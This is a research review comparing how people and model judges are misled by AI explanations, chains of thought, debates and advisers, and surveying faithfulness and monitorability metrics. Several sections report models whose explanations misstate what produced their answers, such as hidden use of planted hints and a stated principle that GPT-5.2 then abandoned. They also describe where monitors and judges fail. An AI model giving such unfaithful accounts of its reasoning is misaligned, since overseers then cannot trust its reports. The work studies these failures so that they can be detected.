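Only the one-sided post-hoc explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers, and only by about 4 points. Since 25 people judged four wrong answers each, that is about four more mistakes in 100 decisions, which could easily be chance. Chains of thought raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so these figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that chains of thought also make people accept answers regardless of correctness. False trust, which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw no explanation.

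For comparison, in Cai and colleagues' tests, chains of thought raised the share of wrong answers that model judges accepted by about 14 percentage points. People may therefore resist a bad chain of thought better than models do, although the problems, explanations and rewards all differed between the two experiments. Other studies have found people easier to mislead. Palod and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2025) in which deliberately deceptive explanations could persuade people more than accurate ones.

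The last column of the table is more worrying, because people found DeepSeek-V3's one-sided explanations the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and DeepSeek-R1's own chain of thought the least helpful. DeepSeek-V3 wrote its post-hoc explanations after seeing only the problem and the answer, so it could describe how DeepSeek-R1 reached the answer only if it happened to reconstruct the same reasoning. The chain of thought may not be faithful either, and people had reasons to dislike it, since it is long and repetitive. Still, their ratings didn't depend on whether the text came from the process it was supposed to explain.

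People didn't make better decisions when they felt they understood. When they found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and made the right decision 55.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. In a related finding by Hong and Roth, explanations made participants much more confident but hardly more accurate.

People can also be satisfied with empty explanations. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to start drawing a US state pension. After each of ten practice cases, a third of the participants read an informative explanation, for example, that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. Another third read an empty one, for example, that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The rest read none.

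In a test without explanations, people who had previously read informative explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those who had read empty explanations and 2.87 years for those who had read none. But the two groups that had read explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent that provided them, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction was almost unrelated to how well people did on the test.

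But not every explanation pleases people. Shymanski and colleagues expected people to be more satisfied with empty explanations than with none, but they weren't. An earlier chess experiment, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), had the same result. An empty explanation there might be that a move was the most advantageous, and an informative one that it forked the king and rook. People solved test puzzles better after the informative explanations but were no more satisfied with them.

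### Debates in front of human and model judges

Experiments on debate have the longest history of giving people and models the same persuasive material. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two debaters argue for opposing answers, and a less knowledgeable judge picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Consultancy resembles a one-sided explanation, while debate resembles the arguments for and against that helped participants in Palod and colleagues' study reject wrong answers.

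In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) asked human judges questions about a text the judges could not read. The judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancy, in which one person argues for a single answer. Consultants arguing for a wrong answer deceived the judges 40% of the time. When AI systems did the arguing, debate had no advantage (78% after debate, 80% after consultancy), partly because the models of 2023 argued poorly for wrong answers.

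*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) showed debates between language models to 30 people and several model judges. Accuracy rose from 48% without the debates to 76% with them for the models, and from 60% to 88% for people, a gain of 28 points for both. This is the best evidence that debate helps people and models equally, but equal average gains don't show that the same debates misled both.

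Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues used model judges as stand-ins for people on a wider range of tasks, and added a condition in which the judge answered alone. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that, in that study, debate did not consistently beat answering alone when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. Much of the benefit in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from debaters passing on facts that the judge couldn't see. Chains of thought probably helped model judges in a similar way in Hong and Roth's experiments.

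Carro and colleagues report that Elasky and colleagues (2026) found debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues in which debate worked best of four supervision methods, but all four worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

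The largest direct comparison is the October 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues themselves, in which 507 people took part across five conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 debated statements about obscure scientific and technological subjects, and the judges chose between the two statements before and after reading. The models in this table had no assigned beliefs about the subject:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
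|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate corrects people's judgements but doesn't reliably help weaker models. The changes support this conclusion, but people and models had very different starting points. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the subject, while most of the models answered most questions correctly before the debates. After the debates, every model in the table except Gemma was still right far more often than people were.

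To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also instructed models to hold false beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 then went from 13% correct before the debate to 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. The simulated participants rarely gave up their false beliefs, but that may only be because they were following instructions, whereas a person who holds a false belief has no instruction to keep it.

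A single adviser lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy more than people's. Without an assigned belief, Claude's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%, while people's fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop well within chance variation. People's smaller drop isn't clear evidence that they resist advisers better, because they started near 50% and had less accuracy to lose. Rahman and colleagues found a similar weakness in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where GPT-4o and a small Qwen model became much less accurate when an adviser argued for the wrong side of claims about Covid and climate change.

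### Three ways the errors could line up

Average shifts can't show whether the same explanations mislead people and models. Suppose researchers show a group of people and a model judge 100 unfaithful explanations, and each believes 60. They might believe the same 60, or they might have as few as 20 in common. Invented counts show what three possibilities would predict item by item:

| Possibility | Both believe it | Only people believe it | Only the judge believes it | Neither believes it |
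|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | 55 | 5 | 5 | 35 |
| Models more credulous | 55 | 5 | 25 | 15 |
| People more credulous | 55 | 25 | 5 | 15 |

A model judge that makes the same errors as people can predict their reactions, but it can't flag the explanations that fool them. A less credulous judge can flag some of these, though it predicts reactions less accurately. If models are more credulous than people, the judge will raise false alarms about explanations that wouldn't fool readers, but most of the explanations it rejects would also fail to convince people.

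People and OpenAI models disagreed on too many individual answers for their errors to be largely the same, although the averages from Palta and colleagues make the errors look shared, since arguments for wrong answers raised everyone's ratings. The low agreement on ChangeMyView also suggests a difference between people and models, though nobody measured how well people would have agreed with each other.

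More of the evidence suggests that models are more credulous than people. Supporting arguments moved models' ratings of wrong answers twice as far as people's, and a single adviser reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy more than people's. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), model judges were also more likely than people to pass explanations of software failures, but most of that difference was in judgments of brevity, where models passed about 90% and people 58%. Models and people agreed well on whether an explanation identified the cause and suggested a remedy.

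Even so, model judges differ in how credulous they are, and the same judge can change with the prompt. On ChangeMyView, where half of the replies had persuaded the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% and GLM-4.7 about 33%. When Chen, Chen and Li asked Gemini to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, instead of playing the poster, its acceptance rate fell to about 20%, well below the posters' own. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found that strong models gave debate speeches lower scores than people did. Some of the judges in JUPE hardly responded to explanations.

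The main evidence that people are more credulous than model judges is their poor accuracy after reading debates and how helpful they found DeepSeek-V3's explanations. But the debate result reflects what people already knew as much as how easily they were persuaded, and no model judge rated the DeepSeek-V3 explanations.

The data fit partial overlap better than any of the three possibilities. Explanations tend to move people and models in the same direction, but each makes many errors that the other doesn't. The older models moved further than people towards wrong answers, but a researcher can't assume that a current judge or a different prompt would give the same result.

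None of these experiments had both people and current models decide whether to believe the same explanations that the researchers knew were unfaithful. The newest models that Palta and colleagues tested date from early 2025, and the arguments in their study weren't about an AI system's behaviour. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues that comes closer on the human side. People in that study trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as responses with genuine ones when they saw each alone.

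An easy first step would be to show current models the explanations from Palod and colleagues' experiment and ask them the same questions. That wouldn't be enough, because DeepSeek-V3 may sometimes have reconstructed DeepSeek-R1's reasoning correctly. A proper test needs explanations that an experiment has shown to misreport the cause of an answer, and a condition in which people and models see no explanation. It also needs several people to judge each item, so that researchers can compare agreement between people and models with agreement among people.

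## Judging chains of thought against measured causes

A chain of thought is unusually easy to experiment on because the target model writes it piece by piece, and each new piece depends on the text so far. A researcher can delete a sentence, or restart the model halfway through, and see what changes. These experiments show which parts of the text mattered, so researchers can use the results to check whether a reader picked out the right parts.

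### Deleting one sentence

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested people in this way. They had two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve simple school maths problems, and split the chains of thought into sentences. For a given target sentence, they removed one earlier sentence, kept everything else, and let the model write the target sentence again. The target depends on the removed sentence if the new version differs in meaning:

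$$c \to t \quad \text{if} \quad M(q, T \setminus c) \not\approx M(q, T)$$

Here $q$ is the maths problem, $T$ is all the text before the target sentence $t$, and $T \setminus c$ is the same text without the earlier sentence $c$. $M$ is the sentence the model writes next. The model always chose its most probable next word, so random variation couldn't change the result. Another language model rated how similar the old and new versions of the sentence were, and the researchers kept only the clear cases. They checked 200 of these ratings by hand and found no mistakes.

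In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how many metres he runs in a week. The target sentence states that each sprint is 60 metres. Readers had to choose between four earlier sentences:

- a remark that James is doing sprints
- a restatement of the problem that includes the 60-metre figure
- "Hmm, let me break this down step by step"
- a suggestion to start by understanding the components.

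The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Without that sentence, the model wrote one beginning "So first, maybe I should find" in place of the target sentence. Readers saw this alternative opening as a hint and knew that exactly one of the four options was right. The restatement looks like the obvious choice, but deleting it doesn't change the target sentence, probably because the 60-metre figure is also in the problem.

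Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 such questions. They were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best of them scored 48%. They had bonus payments as an incentive and spent an average of 52 seconds on each question. People who took longer, had a scientific background or had experience with AI did no better.

Agreement among participants was also a poor guide to the right answer. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that choice was right on 10 of them (40%). Guessing would have been right on about six, so the difference could be luck.

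People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought but only 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. Their intuitions about Qwen's text therefore misled them. But there were only about 25 questions for each model, so part of the difference may come from which questions the researchers happened to select.

Levy and colleagues conclude that people and models use chains of thought in fundamentally different ways. Their experiment is good evidence that readers can't tell which sentence triggers another. It is weaker evidence that readers misunderstand how the model reached its answer, because a sentence can change without changing the solution. In a problem about a 200-gigabyte download, the target sentence depended on a proposal to break the problem into parts. When the researchers deleted the proposal, the model made it again in slightly different words, and the target sentence didn't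 appear at that point. A reader could follow the arithmetic perfectly and still fail to identify the proposal as the sentence the target depended on.

No language model took the test, so nobody knows whether a model judge would do better than 29%.

### The structure that readers see

Despite their poor scores, people who share a set of definitions can agree very well on how a chain of thought fits together. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) turns chains of thought into diagrams in which each step has a type, such as a plan or a deduction, and arrows connect it to the earlier steps it builds on, checks or contradicts. Two people independently annotated each of 31 chains, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.89 for the types of step and 0.92 for the arrows.

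The researchers then compared this visible structure with measurements of how much each step depends on earlier ones. They used an existing method, Thought Anchors, which blocks the model from using one earlier step while it processes a later one and measures how much the probabilities of the later step's words change. If the arrows reflect how the model uses its text, the changes should be largest between steps that the arrows connect.

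The measured scores predicted the arrows better than chance, but not significantly better than a rule that connects each step to the ones just before it. Nearby steps tend to be related in both the text and the computation, but the two otherwise had little in common.

Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the diagrams. Language models drew nearly all of the 1,260 diagrams in the full dataset, and on the hand-annotated chains their arrows had an F1 score of only 0.65 (F1 penalizes both missed and spurious arrows, and a perfect score is 1). But the result fits what Levy and colleagues found using a different method. It also shows that a model judge could agree with people almost perfectly about the structure of a chain of thought and still be wrong about which steps influenced which.

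Lee and colleagues also follow the arrows to find that about 80% of the erroneous steps in reasoning models' chains of thought have no connection to the final answer. They infer that the models mostly don't use their mistakes. That may be true, but the arrows show what the text appears to build on, and the researchers found in their own comparison that this is a weak guide to what the model used.

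A chain of thought contains information that can help a judge find mistakes, even if the judge can't tell which steps mattered. When a reasoning model commented favourably on one of its own steps in maths and science problems, the step was correct 78% of the time, compared with 66% for uncertain comments and 46% for negative ones. A language model decided which steps were correct, but it was shown only the earlier steps that each one built on, so the later comments shouldn't have influenced its decisions.

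### Restarting the model after each step

Measuring a sentence's influence by deleting it can exaggerate the importance of trivial wording. In one of the problems used by Levy and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 worked out the price of 16 glasses and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" Whether it wrote this depended on the chain's opening words, "Okay, let's see", 17 sentences earlier. Those words are unlikely to have played an important part in the reasoning. The model was probably about as likely to check its result as to state it, and a tiny change determined which it did.

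Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid this problem by measuring probabilities. They stop a chain of thought at each step and have the model finish it 50 times, with some randomness, to see how often it reaches its original answer. A step's importance is the change that it brings about, which they call its advantage:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the probability of reaching the original answer from the text so far, $s$, and $Q(s, a)$ is the probability after adding step $a$. In a geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences that look almost equally important on the page, each raising a possible error. The first was about the problem setup, and adding it didn't change the probability of reaching the model's final answer, which was correct. The second was about the coordinates of point A, where the model had made a sign error, and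 adding it raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

With 50 attempts on each side of a step, the method could reliably detect only jumps of about 28 percentage points or more. The researchers therefore pooled neighbouring steps over which the probability stayed level. They called a step consequential if it was at least 95% certain to have changed the probability by more than 10 points. Only about 2% of steps met this standard in the chains of thought used to test the judges, which came from the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

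Four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters then read the chains of thought and rated the importance of each step. The researchers ranked the steps by rating and scored each model using PR-AUC, which is roughly the share of top-ranked steps that are truly consequential, averaged over different cutoffs in the ranking. Random ratings would score about 0.02, the proportion of all steps that are consequential. Even a perfect judge couldn't reach 1 because the measurements contain noise, so the researchers estimated a ceiling by using half of the model's attempts to predict the results from the other half.

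The larger judges did better than chance, but the best of them reached only about a ninth of the ceiling. Training the judges on measured examples helped, though much more when the target model's final answer was wrong:

| Final answer | Random ratings | Trained judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | about 0.02 | 0.28 to 0.30 | about 0.6 |
| Correct | about 0.02 | 0.07 to 0.10 | 0.51 to 0.64 |

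The gap also appears in the steps that the trained judges rated most important. Among the top 0.5% of steps by their ratings, 55% to 60% were consequential when the answer was wrong, compared with 8% to 16% when it was correct. Du and colleagues note that the judges may have done better on wrong answers partly because the small model often seemed to invent the wrong answer in its last step. A judge could therefore do fairly well just by flagging the step that states the answer.

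Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones after training, and the researchers take this as a sign that the text contains little usable information about a step's importance. This seems plausible, because a step's advantage depends on what the model would have written otherwise. If a calculation is essential to the solution but the model was certain to do it sooner or later, its advantage is zero, even though a careful reader would call it important. To do well, a judge has to know how capable the target model is as well as what it wrote.

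For the same reason, judges can score low on this test even if they understood the reasoning. Their low scores mean that a judge's opinion of which steps are important shouldn't be used to measure what changed the model's chance of reaching its answer. The judges were also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which might do better.

This experiment tested only language models as judges, whereas Levy and colleagues tested only people. The two scores can't be compared directly, because the people had to find what changed the next sentence and the models had to find what changed the final answer.

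### Readable and complete reasoning

Other researchers have given model judges the easier task of deciding whether a person could follow a chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) provides a prompt for rating legibility (whether a person can read and follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer), each from 0 to 4. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, five reasoning models scored 95% to 100% of the maximum on both measures for difficult questions they had answered correctly.

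The researchers say clearly that these scores don't measure faithfulness. In an example from their prompt, a chain of thought works out that a triangle's longest side is 5. It then retracts this, applies an imaginary "Newton's law of triangles" and gets 2.92, but the model's final answer is 5. The chain gets full marks for legibility and coverage because the reasoning for the right answer is there and anyone can read it. This suits the scores' purpose, which is to warn developers if models stop reasoning in readable language.

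The human validation was minimal. A person judged one chain of thought about a chemistry problem to be perfect, and the researchers made worse versions of it by adding flowery nonsense or cutting steps. They adjusted the judge's prompt until its scores matched their expectations, so this step partly served to build the measure and was not an independent test. They then damaged many more chains automatically, for example by encoding the text or removing paragraphs, and the scores fell as they should. They didn't compare the judge's ratings with those of a group of people, although both scales are defined by what a human reader can follow.

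Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, tested the coverage scale on 450 maths solutions in which people had marked every step as correct. They removed up to 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution, so a typical 13-step solution was missing six steps. Three model judges still gave an average score of about 3 out of 4, meaning that "most, but not all" of the necessary reasoning was present.

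One likely reason model judges overrate chains of thought with missing steps is that a capable judge can fill in a step so easily that it doesn't notice the gap. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's ability determines which steps it treats as optional. A model judge may therefore call a chain of thought complete when a person couldn't follow it, and this could get worse as judges become more capable. The evidence for overrating isn't ideal, however, because the reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which was given the missing steps, rather than from people.

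The same researchers also planted errors by having a language model rewrite one step so that it no longer followed from the others. The judges did two tasks. In one, they checked a single step against the text before it, and in the other they looked for an error anywhere in the full solution:

| Judge | Altered steps flagged | Sound steps flagged | Altered solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged |
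|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 11% | 89% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% | 30% | 88% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 10% | 94% | 40% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged the most altered steps, but only because it flagged more steps in general. Its discriminability, calculated with the formula Cai and colleagues use, was about 2.1, the same as GPT-4.1's, while o4-mini reached 2.7. On full solutions, discriminability fell to between 1.1 and 1.8, and the judges located the error exactly in only 56% to 68% of cases.

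This is better understood as a test of whether judges can check an argument. Mittal and Arike describe it as a test of faithfulness, but a step that doesn't follow logically may still have led the model to its answer. The judges had all the evidence they needed in the text, yet they reported errors in about half of the solutions that people had approved.

### Three readings of the same chains

A common test of faithfulness is to plant a hint in the prompt, much as Turpin and colleagues did with the order of the options, and check whether its use is disclosed in the chain of thought. If the hint changes the answer, the cause is known, and the only remaining step is to read the chain of thought. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows that the way this step is done has a large effect on the result.

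Twelve open-weight models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints pointing to a wrong answer. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, and classified every chain of thought with three classifiers. The first searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same patterns and passed any chain without a match to a panel of three language models. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

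The pattern search rated 74.4% of the chains faithful, the patterns with the panel 82.6%, and Claude 69.7%. The size of the gap depended on the type of hint:

| Hint | Patterns and panel | Claude | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else's suggestion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Data attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
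| Improperly obtained information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Grading code | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

Kappa was only 0.06 because Claude applied a stricter standard than the panel method to the same text. Of 2,034 chains with someone else's suggestion, the panel method accepted 883 that Claude rejected, and Claude accepted only two that the panel method rejected. The panel method accepted 97% of the chains and Claude accepted 54%. With rates that far apart, kappa can't be higher than about 0.06, however consistent the classifiers are, so the low value doesn't show that they were responding to different things.

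In a typical disagreement, the chain of thought mentions that a professor suggested B, then says that careful analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The pattern search counts this as faithful because the chain mentions the professor. Claude counts it as unfaithful because the chain presents the analysis, not the professor's suggestion, as the reason for the answer.

Young considers both readings defensible, but Claude's fits better if "faithful" means that an explanation correctly reports what produced the answer. The model gave a different answer without the hint, so a claim that it reached B independently is probably false. For someone monitoring the model, the mention might be enough, since it reveals that the hint was there and might have influenced the answer. Neither reading is reliable in every case. Claude also accepted a vague reference to the "expected format" as an admission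 of using data attached to the question, which seems generous. Without human labels, we don't know which classifier people would agree with.

The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the panel method, with a faithfulness rate of 98.9%, but seventh with Claude, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B was ninth with the panel method and third with Claude. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, but the 95% interval was wide (0.16 to 0.90) because there were only 12 models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 94.8% with the panel method and 74.8% with Claude. An earlier study, which used different prompts and another version of the model, reported 39%. A developer who chose a model by its published faithfulness rate might be making a choice that depends partly on which classifier was used.

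Even when a chain of thought mentions a hint, the sentence that mentions it may not have affected the answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B moral dilemmas with and without a hint suggesting a verdict. The model agreed with the suggested verdict in 37% of cases without the hint and 95% with it. The share of chains with at least one step that measurably affected the answer fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. With the hint, the model was usually going to give the suggested verdict before it had written anything. A classifier that reads only the chain can't detect when the reasoning made no difference to the answer.

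### Asking what would happen

Claude and the pattern search differ because they answer different questions. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* tests more clearly how much the question matters, because the right answer can be computed. It uses requests denied under fixed rules, such as applications for public housing. One family has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a denial. Gemma-4-12B explained only that the assets were too high. This is true, but a family that reduced its assets and applied again would still be denied because of the home.

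The study scores the judges by AUROC, the chance that working advice gets a higher rating than useless advice, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_w > r_u) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(r_w = r_u)$$

$r_w$ and $r_u$ are the ratings of a working and a useless explanation. Suppose two working explanations get ratings of 5 and 4, and two useless ones get 4 and 2. The judge ranks three of the four pairs correctly and ties on the other, so its AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875. AUROC doesn't depend on how high a judge's ratings are overall, but a judge that gives nearly everything the same rating will have many ties, which pull its score towards 0.5.

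The three judges rated the same explanations on both questions:

| Judge | AUROC when asked whether the reasons are correct | AUROC when asked whether the changes would work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The low scores for correctness are mostly due to the question itself. The study also computed whether each explanation named a rule that had really applied. For the smaller open models' explanations, this exact check separated working from useless advice with an AUROC of 0.93 when a request had only one reason for denial, but 0.49, about chance, when it had several. So even a judge that was always right about the reasons would not have helped with requests that had several.

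The judges' correctness ratings, however, barely distinguished explanations that named a rule that had applied from explanations that did not name one (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56). The judges rated almost every explanation highly, so a high correctness rating wasn't good evidence that the explanation was correct.

Asking several questions in one prompt had only a small effect. On the same explanations, GPT-6 Luna's AUROC on whether the changes would work was 0.96 when it answered all the questions in one prompt and 0.97 when it answered each in a separate call. With separate calls, the AUROC of its overall quality ratings fell from 0.94 to 0.89, probably because the ratings no longer came straight after the question about the changes.

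"Working advice" is a lenient label. An explanation qualifies if some change to the facts it cites would get the request allowed, even if it doesn't specify that change. When the researchers had three models tell applicants exactly what to change and tested those changes, the advice succeeded in only 59% to 64% of the cases with this label. The study's test readers were language models, so it can't show whether human applicants would notice the problem.

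Asking about outcomes does not by itself make a judge reliable. Levy and colleagues asked people which deletion would change the next sentence, and people barely beat chance. Du and colleagues asked judges to estimate how a step changed the chance of reaching an answer, and they also did badly. A strong judge can work out how a change would affect a housing decision because the decision follows from written rules. No such rules exist for what a language model will write next, so a judge that has only the chain of thought has to guess.

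## Scoring self-explanations with a model as the only reader

Researchers can score a self-explanation by a model judge's simulation gain, calculated from the judge's guesses about what the target model will do. This requires no human readers, so researchers can score thousands of explanations, or reward a model for writing ones that score higher.

### Explanations that give the answer away

An explanation can help a judge just by stating the answer, which Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. Their judge was T5, a small language model that predicted other models' answers to common-sense questions and entailment problems (which ask whether one sentence follows from another). An explanation leaks if the judge can predict the answer from it without seeing the question. For example, one explanation ends with "you are likely to be exhausted", and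 "exhaustion" was among the answer options.

To control for this, the researchers compute the simulation gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then average the two:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(G_0 + G_1), \qquad G_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i = k}\left(\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i, \hat e_i] - \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i]\right)$$

Here $k_i$ is 1 if explanation $i$ leaks and 0 if it doesn't, and $n_k$ is the number of explanations in group $k$. The first bracket is 1 if the judge correctly predicts the target model's answer $\hat y_i$ from the question $x_i$ and the explanation $\hat e_i$, and the second is 1 if it does so from the question alone. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 10 points, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points. The ordinary gain is 8 points, but LAS is zero.

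With explanations from one of the models, T5 predicted 93.7% of answers to the entailment problems, but LAS was −15.8 points because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead it. Leakage isn't necessarily a fault, since explanations written by people also leaked about 85% of the time on the common-sense questions and 97% on the entailment problems, as estimated with T5.

Three of the researchers then acted as the judge on 600 items. Of the 159 explanations that had helped T5, 50 also helped the human reader, 104 made no difference, often because a person could guess the answer without help, and 5 did harm. The counts for all 600 items give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.18. This somewhat understates the real agreement, because different researchers made the predictions with and without the explanation. Crowdworkers' ratings of the explanations didn't track LAS either. The best predictor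 of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) instead prevents leakage by withholding the explanation for the test question. The benchmark consists of yes/no questions on 12 safety-related topics, such as sycophancy and power seeking. For each test question, GPT-4 is given ten similar questions with the target model's answers and explanations, and uses them to predict how likely the target model is to answer yes. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities of a yes, where 0 is a perfect prediction.

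None of the four explanation methods reliably helped. For one small target model, the average divergence was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with them. For the other, it was 0.08 without explanations and between 0.08 and 0.10 with them. GPT-4 could use a good explanation, because describing an artificial target model's decision rule cut the divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and giving the rule's exact weights cut it to 0.16. So the four methods' explanations probably contained little that GPT-4 couldn't learn from the answers alone.

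Ten people each spent 40 hours making the same kind of predictions on a sample of the questions. Overall, no method clearly helped them either. But on hiring decisions, two kinds of explanation helped people but not GPT-4, which was already doing well without explanations. Mills and colleagues therefore present the benchmark as a supplement to human tests and warn that it may miss explanations that would help people.

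More recent metrics still have trouble with leakage. *ConSim* hides the names of the target model's categories behind labels such as "Class_0", so that the judge can't just solve the classification task itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tests this with a useless explanation that only names the predicted category, such as "surgeon". This explanation outscored every real concept-based method because it told the judge what the hidden labels meant. With the names visible, the judge scored above 70% on several datasets with no information about the target model. The target model had misclassified half of the test items, so a judge that scored 70% shared at least 40% of the model's mistakes.

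### Normalized Simulatability Gain

The most extensive case for a metric without human readers comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They start from the principle that anyone who has read a faithful explanation should be better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions. The judge sees the original question, the target model's answer and a counterfactual question, and makes its prediction once without the explanation and once with it. Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

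$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

For GPT-5.2, the judges' predictions were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so NSG is 34.7%, meaning that errors fell by about a third. This is a net figure, because an explanation can also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

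Normalizing can reverse the ranking of two models. Gemini 3 Pro's explanations raised accuracy by 8.1 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 7.8, but Flash has the higher NSG (30.8% versus 28.4%) because the judges made fewer errors about it to begin with.

#### Related inputs from real records

The result depends heavily on the choice of counterfactuals. Earlier researchers mostly wrote them by editing a question, often one fact at a time, which can create impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues tried one such method on breast cancer records, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

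The researchers take pairs of real records from six public datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, staff turnover, income and bank marketing. They sort numbers such as age into ranges, then pair records that differ on at most two features (a Hamming distance of two or less). Each record's set of neighbours must also contain a mix of true outcomes, such as patients with and without heart disease. A template then turns each record into a short description. A seventh dataset, of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, has no such records, so the researchers generate its scenarios with a program. The seven datasets supply 1,000 pairs each, or 7,000 in total.

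#### Results for 18 models

The target models were six from the Qwen 3 family, four from Gemma 3, three each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and two from Gemini 3. Every model's explanations helped the judges on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the lowest NSG. Gemma 3 4B, also a small model, had the highest, well above Claude Opus 4.5 at 28.4%. A model may score high partly because it follows simple rules that are easy to state, so it would be a mistake to read these scores as a ranking of honesty.

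The averages hide large differences between subjects. NSG was 42.8% on diabetes but 6.0% on the car dilemmas, where the judges did worse with several models' explanations than without them. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored −30.4% there.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. All five judges had relied on the stated principle and predicted this choice incorrectly. The paper calls such cases egregious unfaithfulness and finds them in about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. That label is a little strong, because the count includes every case in which all five judges were wrong with the explanation, even if they would also have been wrong without it.

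A judge can't avoid some errors because the target model may answer the same question differently each time. The researchers estimated that a judge who knew Qwen 3 32B's most common answer to every question would reach an NSG of 77.8%. The measured NSG was 35.6%, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

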